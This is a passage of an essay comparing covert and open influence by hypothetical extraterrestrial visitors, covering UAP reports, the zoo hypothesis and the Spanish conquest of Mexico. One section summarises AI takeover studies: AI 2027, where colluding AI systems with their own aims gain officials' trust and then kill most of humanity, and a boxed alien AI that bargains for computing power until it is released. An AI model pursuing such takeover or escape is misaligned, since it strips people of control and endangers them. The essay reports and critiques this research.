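Yudkowsky thinks that the great majority of possible visitors would never arrive quietly and then show themselves occasionally. Vinding's estimates, however, are for visitors to a planet where humans still exist, which excludes any that would have consumed everything. Suppose, for illustration, that visitors reach 100 living planets. They consume everything on 90, act openly on 6 and stay quiet on 4. Quiet visitors are then only 4 per cent of all visitors, but 40 per cent of those on the 10 planets that still have inhabitants.

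The same correction makes it less likely that anyone is here. Of the 910 planets that still have inhabitants, only 10 have visitors, so the chance of having visitors falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The chance of having quiet ones rises only slightly, from 4 in 1,000 to 4 in 910. Our existence is therefore a good answer to the claim that any visitors now present would have consumed the Solar System, but it is barely a reason to believe in quiet visitors.

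Humanity's survival so far does little to predict how future visitors would behave. It is evidence only about visitors who have already had the chance to destroy humans, so those who arrive next year could be of any kind, including the kind that consumes everything.

### Vinding's numbers

Vinding starts with two guesses of 10 per cent each. The first is the chance that some advanced civilisation could have reached Earth by now if it had wanted to. The second is the chance that such a civilisation would be here, which Vinding checks by asking how likely humans would be to keep probes around other planets with life if they could. Multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent *prior*, the probability that an advanced civilisation is here before considering what anyone has seen on or around Earth.

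If visitors are here, Vinding gives a 10 per cent chance that they leave no trace, a 30 per cent chance that people see them occasionally, and a 60 per cent chance that their presence is obvious. If there are no visitors, Vinding gives a 98 per cent chance that people see nothing truly unusual and about a 1.5 per cent chance that they occasionally see truly unusual craft, such as secret human ones.

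Now imagine 100,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 with visitors and 99,000 without.

- On 100 of the planets with visitors and 97,020 of those without, nobody sees anything unusual. If that describes Earth, the chance of visitors is 100 in 97,120, or about 0.1 per cent.
- On 300 of the planets with visitors and 1,485 of those without, people occasionally see truly unusual craft. If that describes Earth, the chance is 300 in 1,785, or about 17 per cent.

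Vinding doesn't insist on these figures and grants that a prior even a few orders of magnitude lower could be defensible. Both results fall almost in step with it:

| Prior | If nobody has seen anything unusual | If people occasionally see truly unusual craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

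The information motive supports two of the inputs, the chance that visitors would come and the chance that they would hide. Someone who found the motive implausible might cut the first from 10 per cent to 1 and the second from 10 per cent to 2. The 0.1 per cent in the table's first row would then fall to 0.002 per cent.

The second column of results is even more sensitive to the figure of 1.5 per cent. If a planet without visitors had a 15 per cent chance of such sightings, the 17 per cent would fall to 2. At 30 per cent, sightings would be equally likely with and without visitors, so they would not be evidence either way.

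Vinding thinks the evidence looks more like occasional sightings than no trace, and cites the 2004 Nimitz encounter, in which US Navy pilots reported an object that Vinding doubts was a bird, balloon, helicopter or drone. But the 1.5 per cent is the chance of seeing craft that really are extraordinary. People certainly have unexplained reports, which any planet with pilots, cameras and balloons would accumulate. If such reports are almost certain with or without visitors, they leave the prior at about 1 per cent.

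Vinding argues that a chance far below 17 per cent, even 1 in 1,000 or lower, would justify some thought about what to do if visitors were already here.

### What could count against a hidden visitor

Suppose visitors never leave a trace. In the example, nobody would see anything unusual on all 1,000 planets with visitors and on 97,020 of those without. The chance of visitors on a planet where nobody sees anything unusual is then 1,000 in 98,020, or 1.02 per cent, up from a prior of 1 per cent. So even if visitors hide perfectly, the lack of sightings is almost no evidence that they are there. It just doesn't lower the chance of visitors, as it would if they were likely to be seen.

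The same is true of covert influence on Earth. If a council opens the gates after an ordinary debate, a townsman may suspect that the admiral arranged it. He would expect to find no clues if the admiral were skilful, but also if there were no admiral. To support his suspicion, he needs evidence that is more likely if it is true than if it is false, such as a payment to the clerk.

Lane says the missing proof "tells us little", because visitors who had studied humans closely would be good at deceiving them. Lane also shows how much the assessment of a report depends on the prior. For a well-attested event with a 5 per cent chance of a hoax or mistake, a prior of 1 per cent gives a 9.2 per cent chance of an alien explanation, while a prior of 10 per cent gives 52.6 per cent. Two people can therefore accept the same report and still disagree about what probably caused it. Better reports don't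 automatically settle the matter, since a doubter can always suppose there was an ordinary cause that nobody has thought of.

To get round this, Lane proposes ranking reports by how well attested and hard to explain they are, then checking whether those near the top show the behaviour the theory predicts: an interest in advanced weapons, avoidance of cities and few returns to the same exposed spot. The theory could fail this test, which is an advantage over saying that the visitors are too clever to catch. Passing would prove less, because military sites have many sensors, so well-recorded puzzles will collect around advanced weapons even if no aliens are interested in them. Lane also allows for visitors whose equipment sometimes breaks down and who sometimes fake radar signals, which makes it easy to explain away reports that don't fit.

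In Hanson's theory the visitors want people to notice them, and in Lane's they don't, so sightings fit Hanson's theory and a lack of sightings fits Lane's. Anyone who switches between the theories as the evidence changes will never be proved wrong, and so will learn nothing from the evidence.

### The official record on aerial phenomena

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official name for what most people call UFOs. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* covers 319 reports received between June 2024 and May 2025. Investigators resolved 114 of them, archived 191 (three in five) because there was too little information to analyse, and selected nine for further study by intelligence and scientific specialists. Every resolved case had an ordinary cause. Most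 were balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft or drones, and one was a man with a jet pack.

The previous year's figures were similar. According to *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026), AARO archived 444 of 757 reports for lack of information, and concluded that ordinary objects explained all 292 that it resolved or recommended for closure. AARO's director, Jon Kosloski, has told the US Senate that the office has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings, activity or technology.

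Some cases remain open. When the annual report appeared in July 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) singled out a case in which the US Navy reported about 100 flying objects and two vessels, probably uncrewed, off the coast of Virginia. Other reports, from near sensitive sites, describe objects that seem to outperform any known technology, but none of these included technical data.

The Pentagon has also been publishing old and new UAP files since 8 May 2026. It had released eight batches by 20 November, and *Pentagon UAP files part 8* (Anderson, 2026) finds no proof of alien craft in any of them. The Pentagon describes the archive as a collection of unresolved cases, meaning that the government can't say definitively what people saw, sometimes because it lacks data. The archive leaves out hundreds of sightings that investigators have already attributed to balloons and satellites.

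Whether a case gets resolved depends partly on how good the investigators' tools are. During the year covered by the annual report, AARO used a new modelling tool to identify 238 reported objects as satellites glinting in the sun. That gives some reason to expect ordinary explanations for many of the remaining cases. But the archived cases were archived because the information about them is poor, so they aren't a random sample, and no one can assume that they would all have turned out like the rest.

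The findings are mild evidence against the kind of visitors Hanson describes. Visitors who wanted to impress humans would presumably let good sensors record them doing something impossible at some point, and none of AARO's 1,870 reports is a verified example. The findings are almost no evidence against visitors who leave no trace, because a party working through trade, institutions or robots the size of bacteria would never appear in a register of objects that pilots and sensors detected.

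### When indirect means make sense

Strength alone gives a party no reason for restraint, so Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against anyone who expects very powerful visitors to be subtle just because they are clever. Any reason for restraint has to come from the stronger party's goals and circumstances.

The most durable reason for a far stronger party to use indirect means is that the weaker society is worth more intact, as a port is to an admiral who wants its trade. This is even more true for a scholar who wants to study an undisturbed society. The reason holds only while the stronger party can't get the same thing without the society. Visitors who needed only a record of Earth's living things might copy what they wanted and then have no reason to be careful.

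Rivals can make open force dangerous even when the victim is helpless. An admiral who has nothing to fear from the town may still have much to fear from another fleet that could hear the guns. That danger doesn't shrink as the gap between the admiral and the town widens. But while rivals give a civilisation a reason to act secretly, it can still use violence. In Liu Cixin's novels, the source of Lane's picture of the universe as a dark forest full of hidden hunters, each civilisation destroys any other it finds because waiting is too dangerous.

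A civilisation that is immensely strong at home may have very little strength far from it. If home is 100 light years away, envoys who asked for help in 2026 could not have an answer before 2226. A small party therefore has good reason to work through local allies. Machines that copy themselves would remove this difficulty, and Lane calculates that they could spread through the galaxy's disc in about 5 million years at one-hundredth of the speed of light. So visitors would stay few only if they couldn't build such machines or their government forbade it. The visitors Hanson describes have roughly that kind of government, which worries that its envoys will "go native".

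The remaining possible reason for using indirect means is the stronger party's own rules, but this depends on what they forbid. A ban on killing still allows bribes, loans and newspapers. A ban on interference, as in the zoo hypothesis that aliens have agreed to leave Earth alone, permits only watching. Rules are also the easiest reason to invent, because some rule will fit any behaviour. If we infer a rule only from the visitors' silence, we can't then use it to explain that silence.

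## Scenario studies of contact with extraterrestrials and of AI gaining power

Hanson and Lane each reason from a motive to one kind of visitor. A *scenario study* instead lists the ways an event could go, as systematically as possible, and describes what would follow from each. It doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Armies and oil companies use such studies to prepare for events that nobody can forecast, and a few researchers have written them about contact with an ETI and the arrival of very capable AI.

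### Twenty-seven ways contact could go

Baum and colleagues wrote their 2011 study because they thought most earlier writers had too quickly assumed a single outcome, usually one that matched their own hopes or fears. The geographer Jared Diamond, for instance, warned that extraterrestrials might kill, infect or enslave humans, and complained that astronomers expected a friendly chat. Baum and colleagues wanted readers to practise on many scenarios so that they might recognise the pattern of a real encounter even if its details were new.

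Their overview sorts 27 scenarios by their effect on humanity:

| Effect on humanity | Situation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Humans only detect the ETI | The discovery changes human philosophy |
| | The ETI cooperates | It discusses science, advises on avoiding catastrophe, or solves problems on Earth |
| | The ETI is hostile but fails | Humans overcome the threat |
| Neutral | Humans never notice | The ETI hides, escapes notice by accident, exists in an unfamiliar form, doesn't want to talk, or is too far away |
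| | Humans notice but gain and lose little | The ETI is uninteresting, or a mild nuisance |
| Harmful on purpose | The ETI is selfish | It eats, enslaves or attacks humans |
| | The ETI values everyone's interests equally | It clears Earth for galactic infrastructure, puts Earth's resources to better use, or removes humans as a threat to others |
| Harmful by accident | Physical contact | Disease, an invasive species, or being crushed |
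| | Incompetence | An AI that its makers can't control, self-replicating probes, or a physics experiment that goes wrong |
| | Information | A computer virus, a biological hazard that humans make from what they learn, or demoralisation |

Four of the 27 scenarios, the three selfish ones and the failed invasion, come close to the conquest model. Baum and colleagues cite the ending of *The War of the Worlds* for the failed invasion. Only enslavement requires the visitors to tell anyone what they want. The scenario of an ETI clearing Earth for infrastructure comes from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where aliens demolish the planet to make way for a bypass. The aliens use overwhelming force, but humans have nothing they could hand over to stop them.

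Baum and colleagues warn that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. Similarly, having only four conquests among the 27 scenarios doesn't make conquest unlikely. The counts depend on how the scenarios are divided, and the researchers, who split "humans never notice" into five entries, could as easily have split "attack" into ten by choice of weapon. The count shows only that three researchers who read widely and tried to be thorough found many possibilities that the conquest model omits.

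They do give reasons to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Exponential growth probably can't last on the scale of a galaxy, so any ETI that humans meet has probably learned to use resources sustainably and has less need of Earth's. They allow for exceptions, such as a civilisation that collapsed, recovered and began expanding again. They also note that an ETI may be as divided as humans are. Several factions from one planet might approach Earth with different aims, so one encounter could take several courses at once.

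Covert influence gets much less attention. The text mentions ETI that "manipulate our world (in good ways or bad) while hiding", but the overview has no branch for this and includes hiding only as a neutral scenario. The discussion of hiding adds that unseen visitors might have humanity's interests at heart, or might be waiting to see whether humans can build a sustainable society. The overview also omits trade, although the text suggests that an ETI might draw humans into its economy to sell them things. The text also describes a malicious sender whose message leads people to build a dangerous device, but classifies this as accidental harm.

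These gaps probably come from sorting scenarios by outcome. Manipulation can help or harm, so it has no obvious place in such a list. Sorting by method, with branches for force, trade, information and institutions, would have made covert influence hard to leave out.

### Visitors who stay unseen

*The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), by the astronomer John Ball, is the best-known account of extraterrestrials who stay hidden. It suggests that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. Going by history on Earth, Ball expected advanced civilisations to destroy, tame or absorb most of the backward ones, so that only the most advanced would matter. Ball wrote that the animals in a perfect zoo "do not interact with, and are unaware of, their zookeepers" (quoted in IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). Ball accepted that humans will therefore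 never find the keepers, who don't want to be found and have the means to prevent it (quoted in Universe Today).

In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) later included the zoo hypothesis in a list of ten explanations for why we are unaware of anyone else. The list runs from an empty galaxy to an omnipotent god. Ball favoured combinations that include discreet watchers, and thought it absurd that an advanced civilisation would have failed to notice Earth. The next two entries after the watchers are visitors who study humans and occasionally interfere in their affairs, and visitors for whom Earth is a laboratory experiment.

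Ball placed both of these outside science but did not call them false. If visitors are interfering in human affairs, they may also be interfering in experiments, and then scientists cannot trust any result. That objection works against visitors who can alter any record, but it seems too strong for less capable ones. A visitor who bribed a minister would not need to interfere with physics experiments, and historians can study secret services even when their staff forged documents.

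Writers have proposed many variants of the zoo hypothesis, which differ mainly in why the aliens hide and when they might stop. In some, the aliens are waiting for humans to reach a milestone, such as travel between the stars or political unity. In others, they surround Earth with a false sky, like a planetarium, so that astronomers see an empty universe. In the astronomer Amri Wandel's version, described in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), the aliens care only about societies with advanced technology, so they would have had to hide for only a few hundred or a few thousand years instead of billions.

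That change also helps with an objection in *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021). For nearly all of Earth's history, the only inhabitants to hide from were microbes, dinosaurs, fish and trees. Visitors then would have had no reason to hide and could have settled openly. This is a good objection to the idea that visitors would hide, but a weaker one to the idea that they would leave Earth alone, because they could protect the planet and keep others out without hiding from what lives there.

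If the Galaxy holds many civilisations, getting all of them to keep the rule is a harder problem, because a single visitor who ignored it would end the zoo. If each civilisation independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 37 per cent with 100 civilisations and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

The odds improve if one very old civilisation taught the others its rule or forced it on them. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, examined a version in which each civilisation passes its culture to the next one to arise. This works only if a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive interstellar messages. For each successive pair, Forgan therefore calculated

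H = (speed of light × time between them)² − (distance between them)²

and counted the chain as broken wherever H was negative. In simulated galaxies the chain broke again and again. It broke at least once in all 30 runs of a model in which intelligent life is rare.

The arithmetic behind this result looks doubtful. Light crosses the Galaxy in roughly 100,000 years, so the chain can break only where two successive civilisations arise within about that time of each other. This should seldom happen in the sparse model, where the gaps run up to about 300 million years. Forgan also treats an H of 2,000, in units of squared kiloparsecs, as a head start of about 50 million years. One kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years, so taking the square root of H gives a head start of about 150,000 years. Forgan's conversion would be right for something travelling some 300 times slower than light, which is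 fast for a ship but very slow for a message. The simulations may therefore apply better to civilisations that must visit each other in person than to those that can send their rules by radio. Civilisations may also refuse to obey a rule that reaches them in time.

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, reviewed explanations for why nobody has seen extraterrestrial intelligence and concluded that only two remain plausible: technological civilisations are extremely rare, or they are hiding. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, leans towards rarity. If one technological civilisation arose in the Galaxy each year, about 10 billion would have existed by now, or one for every ten stars. None of them can have taken over Earth, because humans could not then have evolved here. Crawford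 finds it hard to believe that so many independent civilisations all showed the same restraint.

Crawford also proposes testing the zoo hypothesis by searching lunar soil for alien debris. Any civilisation that mines asteroids or builds large structures in space will produce debris. Starlight would push the smallest specks out between the stars, and some would drift into the Solar System and settle on the Moon. Keepers who kept every ship away from Earth might still be unable to stop this dust. Specks of an unusual alloy would show that spacefaring civilisations had existed, though not that anyone is watching now. If careful searches found none, both the zoo hypothesis and a crowded galaxy would look less likely.

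Most versions of the zoo hypothesis offer no such test. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) distinguishes visitors who are merely hard to spot, such as small probes in the asteroid belt, from those who deliberately conceal themselves. Astronomers can search for the probes, but the paper dismisses deliberate concealment as untestable and a distraction from the scientific search. Searching Crawford's dust for anything the keepers failed to remove would make part of that idea testable.

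### When only a message arrives

A civilisation that never leaves home could still affect Earth by radio. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot, British scientists pick up a signal containing a design for a computer, which the government builds. The computer then supplies instructions for making living cells, and eventually a woman. Ministers protect the project because the machine helps them with missile defence, and a company wants the medical discoveries. The scientist who decoded the message comes to believe that its senders mean to take control, and destroys the machine.

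The scientists, the ministers and the company act as intermediaries for their own reasons, and they pay for the whole operation. No ship arrives, and nobody makes a demand. The senders still face a serious difficulty, because they must write instructions that an unknown species can follow with unknown tools. If they are 200 light years away, they must also wait 400 years to learn whether anyone understood.

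A message containing an AI would get round the delay, because the AI, once running, could study its audience and adjust without waiting for instructions from home. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) ask whether anyone could make such a message safe to read. They say that an extraterrestrial civilisation would need fewer resources to destroy humanity with a message than with battleships.

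Humans could print a simple message, such as a picture, and study it by eye, so only its meaning could do harm, for example by causing panic. Reading a longer message would almost certainly require a computer. If the senders had compressed it, reading it would mean running billions of instructions that they had written. Even a typesetting language for mathematical formulas can express any computation, so a document full of equations is also a program.

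Hippke and Learned imagine the most careful recipients they can. A small group finds a message offering a galactic library in the form of a friendly AI. They run the AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. But they built the computer to get answers, so they have to talk to the AI. It offers a cure for cancer and asks for a little more computing power in return. The exchange looks sensible, but it begins a trade with no obvious stopping point. Staff go home and think about what the AI could do for a sick relative. News leaks out, some people come to see the AI as a saviour, and a democratic government may find that most voters want it released.

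Hippke and Learned conclude from this that if there is any chance of release in each period, release will come eventually. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, the chance of release within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes one half after 69 years and continues to rise towards 1. The conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying above some minimum. If the keepers learned from experience and halved the chance every year, the total could never exceed 2 per cent. They could also limit the risk by asking their questions for one year and then setting off the bombs.

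The argument establishes that nobody can certify a complex message as safe, but it does not show that such a message is dangerous. Hippke and Learned judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. They would prefer that people make that decision before one arrives.

### When states compete for a signal

A signal could change human politics even if its senders wanted nothing from humans. Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan argued in 2020 that a radio signal could set off a struggle between the great powers. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian 2020) sets out the steps. A signal might contain, or lead to, knowledge that would let one country dominate the rest. The world has perhaps a dozen radio observatories large enough to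 receive and answer it, few enough for a great power to seize or destroy. Governments might therefore try to monopolise communication with the senders, which could lead to a world war over information.

Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that a real monopoly is very unlikely. They list nine conditions that contact would have to meet to create one. The signal must, for example, come from one of the nearest stars, be intelligible and rich in information, and be so faint that only the largest telescopes can pick it up. It must also contain physics advanced enough to give a decisive advantage yet simple enough for humans to use quickly. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all nine would be 1 in 512.

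They also think Wisian and Traphagan misjudged what equipment is needed. Observatories are expensive because they can look anywhere at a wide range of frequencies. Once astronomers know where a signal comes from and at what frequency, a much simpler receiver will do, and anyone could adapt a satellite dish for somewhere between tens of thousands and a few million dollars. Sending a question to even the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years, so rivals would have time to build their own receivers. A government that kept the discovery secret would also give up the prestige of announcing it.

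However, both sides agree that false beliefs could cause harm. A state might attack an observatory because its leaders wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, or feared that the rival believed it. This resembles the misjudgements in Fearon's model, except that the civilisation that caused the conflict may have died out thousands of years ago. Wisian and Traphagan recommend guarding observatories much as governments guard nuclear sites. Wright and colleagues think that this could create the suspicion it was meant to prevent, and recommend sharing the data openly.

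Researchers who search for signals already have an official policy of openness. Their declaration of principles dates back to 1989 (*SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, 2025), and the International Academy of Astronautics issued a revision in 2026 (Boyle, *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, 2026). Under the new version, disclosure should follow soon after scientists verify a discovery (Cooper, *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, 2026). Crawford points out that these rules are voluntary and nobody can enforce them. Private firms may matter as much as governments, and *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) discusses competition among both.

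Sharing the signal makes the danger that Hippke and Learned describe harder to manage. If every laboratory has a copy of the message, no state can monopolise it, but no committee can destroy it or decide how carefully laboratories run it either. The policy that works best against rivalry between states is therefore close to the worst one if the sender is malicious. Which danger deserves more weight depends on how likely each is, and neither set of scenarios includes those probabilities.

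### AI that gains power without an attack

Writers on AI have also moved away from scenarios of open attack. In older stories, machines start a sudden war against their makers. Three studies published in 2025 describe slower or quieter ways AI could gain power, through economies and governments that keep working much as usual.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a harsh ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and fairly content. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that rely on it will outcompete those that don't. Each replacement makes sense to the firm or government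 that makes it, but also weakens the reason to look after people.

Suppose the port's council gets nine-tenths of its revenue from taxes on the townspeople's wages, so it can't ignore them for long. Machines then take over the docks, and nine-tenths of the revenue comes from the machines' owners instead. The council could now neglect the town and still pay its bills. The owners can afford lawyers and newspapers, the newspapers make the new arrangement seem natural, and the council writes rules to suit the owners. As AI makes more of the decisions in the owners' firms, even the owners may lose control. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity might never recover its influence.

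This scenario is as far from the conquest model as any in this field, but it only partly supports the argument against that model. The argument starts from a party that has goals and chooses among means, and here there may be no such party. The scenario describes how people could lose power without noticing, but it gives no reason to think that a party with a plan would choose this route.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers takeovers planned by people rather than by AI systems. People who want to seize a state have always needed many helpers, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops did not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces that obey one leader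 instead of the law, systems secretly loyal to one person, and a few people having sole use of the most capable systems.

Much of the preparation for an AI-enabled coup could look like ordinary administration. A head of state might replace civil servants with AI to save money, and a defence ministry might automate its forces to keep up with a rival. The legislature could approve every budget and discover only in a crisis that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups, inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. The seizure of power might still be sudden and violent, so only the preparation differs from conquest.

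In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about how a few conquistadors gained control of large states. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Alexander and colleagues (2025), tells one detailed story with two endings. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and both governments fear falling behind. The company's researchers then find signs that their best system has aims of its own.

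In one ending, the company continues without slowing down. The system and its successor give such good advice that officials come to depend on them, and the government, fearing China, rapidly builds robot factories and weapons. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace that mainly serves themselves. They kill most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030, after the robot economy can run without people. They use force only at this last stage, when all it can gain them is the space that people occupy. In the other ending, the company slows down and makes its AI safer, but a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear.

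Most of the criticism concerned the dates. The forecasts behind the story drew on the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete. In 2025, a critic who writes as titotal objected to a version of the forecasting model in which this length keeps doubling and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many take only 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. Under this model, AI can do tasks of any length within five years, almost regardless of how capable it was at the start. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they published a new model that moved their forecast for fully automated programming back by several years. After the advances of 2026, those later dates seem less reliable.

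The scenario's dates matter less here than the route by which AI gains power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned that route in 2025. He objected that the scenario has the most capable AI advance rapidly while everyone else's defences against disease, hacking and manipulation barely improve. People with good AI of their own would be harder to infect or fool. As with the independent witness and the prosecutor's plan, advice from one system has much less power over officials who can check it against advice from another. How far AI can steer people needs to be tested in experiments.

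### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a broader objection. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is usually much slower. A port that wanted a machine to run its customs house would have to amend its laws, retrain its clerks, and settle who pays when the machine seizes the wrong cargo, and a better machine would shorten few of those steps.

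They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. A proof can be checked, but gaining power through a government is open-ended, since nobody can run the same council meeting a thousand times to find out which speech works. If the gap persists, an AI could be far beyond humans in mathematics but only moderately good at politics.

The objection that AI will be adopted slowly does most damage to *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from giving advice to controlling factories and armies within a few years. *AI 2027* offers a partial answer, because its officials hurry out of fear of China, and frightened governments do sometimes skip the usual checks. The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which happens as institutions adopt AI one decision at a time. Slow adoption would delay that process but might not change its outcome. The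 delay could still be valuable if people used it. Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform, and regard society's ability to absorb shocks as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

A version of the objection applies to an ETI. However capable they are, visitors who work through merchants, newspapers and councils can move only as fast as those intermediaries. But the delay might not matter to a civilisation that has already spent thousands of years travelling.

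### Why a good story can mislead

A longer list of scenarios shows more ways that contact could differ from conquest, but not how likely any of them is. Vinding estimated probabilities for a few cases, but the results depended on the initial guesses.

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen as described. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. Yet details also make a story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for likelihood.

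Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982 and published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because every case of invasion followed by suspension is also a case of suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

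The effect can favour either side of the argument about contact. Wells's heat-ray made conquest easy to picture, and a well-told story about hidden visitors or a trusted machine can make covert influence easy to picture too.

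## What the Spanish and Portuguese conquests relied on

Most of the people who fought on the Spanish side in the conquest of the Americas were not Spanish. The Spaniards did demand submission, and the text of that demand survives, but it did very little to win them an empire. The conquest model owes much of its appeal to a shortened version of these events, in which a few hundred Spaniards land, make their demand, and overthrow empires of millions with steel and gunpowder.

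### A demand that few could understand

Spanish jurists and theologians wrote the *Requerimiento* ("requirement") in 1513. Commanders had to read it aloud to the inhabitants of a new territory before they could lawfully attack. The English text in Empire and American Religion's *Requerimiento* (2026) starts with the creation of the world, then states that God put St Peter in charge of the whole human race and that a later pope gave these lands to the Spanish monarchs. It promises that people who accept the Church and the monarchs as their superiors will keep their families, land and freedom, and that nobody will force them to become Christians. If they refuse or delay, it warns, the Spaniards will make war on them, enslave them and take their goods, and the resulting deaths "are your fault". A notary then certifies the reading.

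The *Requerimiento* made a clear, direct demand, but commanders usually read it in Spanish, which their listeners didn't speak, and only occasionally used a translation, according to Milestone Documents' *Requerimiento*. In Fearon's bargaining model, a demand can prevent a war only if the weaker side prefers the terms to fighting, and people can't prefer terms they haven't understood. The historian Lewis Hanke, quoted in PBS's *The Requirement*, describes captains reading the text to trees and empty huts, muttering it into their beards outside sleeping villages, and having it read from the decks of ships as they approached an island. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who denounced the conquistadors' cruelty, said he didn't know whether to laugh or cry at it.

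The reading made more sense as a message to other Spaniards. Clergy had objected that conquest without justification was wrong, and King Ferdinand wanted to restrain the colonisers, so commanders needed a procedure that made their wars legal. Commanders who followed it received a notary's certificate but usually still had to fight.

### How Cortés found allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The historian Matthew Restall puts the number who left Cuba at 450, while Grunberg (2022), in a review of Restall's *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, puts it at nearly 600. The governor of Cuba had not authorised the expedition, so Cortés needed a success large enough to earn the king's forgiveness.

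Two interpreters gave Cortés an advantage that guns could not. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard, spoke Maya, and Malintzin, an indigenous woman, spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Townsend (2003) explains in *Burying the White Gods* that Cortés learned through his translators that the Aztecs gave other cities a choice between tribute and brutal defeat. The Aztecs had made many enemies this way. Warriors and porters from the coastal town of Cempoala joined the Spaniards on their march inland, according to an extract from Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012).

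The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo says the Tlaxcalans then supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. They expected something in return, and had little reason to expect the direct control that Spain would later impose. In their region, a victorious city usually taxed the others but let them keep their own politics and religion.

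Townsend puts more weight on fear. Cortés reported burning more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one of them with over three thousand houses, and wrote that the Tlaxcalans would rather be vassals than see their homes destroyed and their families killed. The two explanations are compatible, since a state with one powerful enemy had good reason to avoid another. But Tlaxcala is a poor example of winning an ally without force, because the Spaniards gained their most useful ally partly by burning its villages.

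Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, that November as a guest of its ruler, Moctezuma. Townsend thinks Moctezuma let him in because a battle outside the city would have been too risky. The Spaniards usually won in open country, and if the Aztecs failed to destroy a few hundred strangers quickly, their subjects might rebel.

### The captive emperor

By his own account, Cortés seized Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. If his account is accurate, this was a remarkable example of indirect rule, in which outsiders govern a society through its own rulers, who keep their titles but lose their independence.

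Townsend finds the story hard to believe. About 500 Spaniards were living in a city of roughly 250,000 and depended on their hosts for every meal. One of Cortés's captains recalled that nobody could go further than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. Cortés also sent no news of this triumph to anyone outside Mexico, although he had men who could build ships.

She dates Moctezuma's arrest to April 1520, when another Spanish captain, Pánfilo de Narváez, landed with a larger force to seize Cortés. Cortés had a legal reason to claim an earlier date. The Spanish king could annex only territory that submitted voluntarily or that his forces took in a just war. If Moctezuma had already submitted peacefully, the Aztecs who later fought back would count as rebels.

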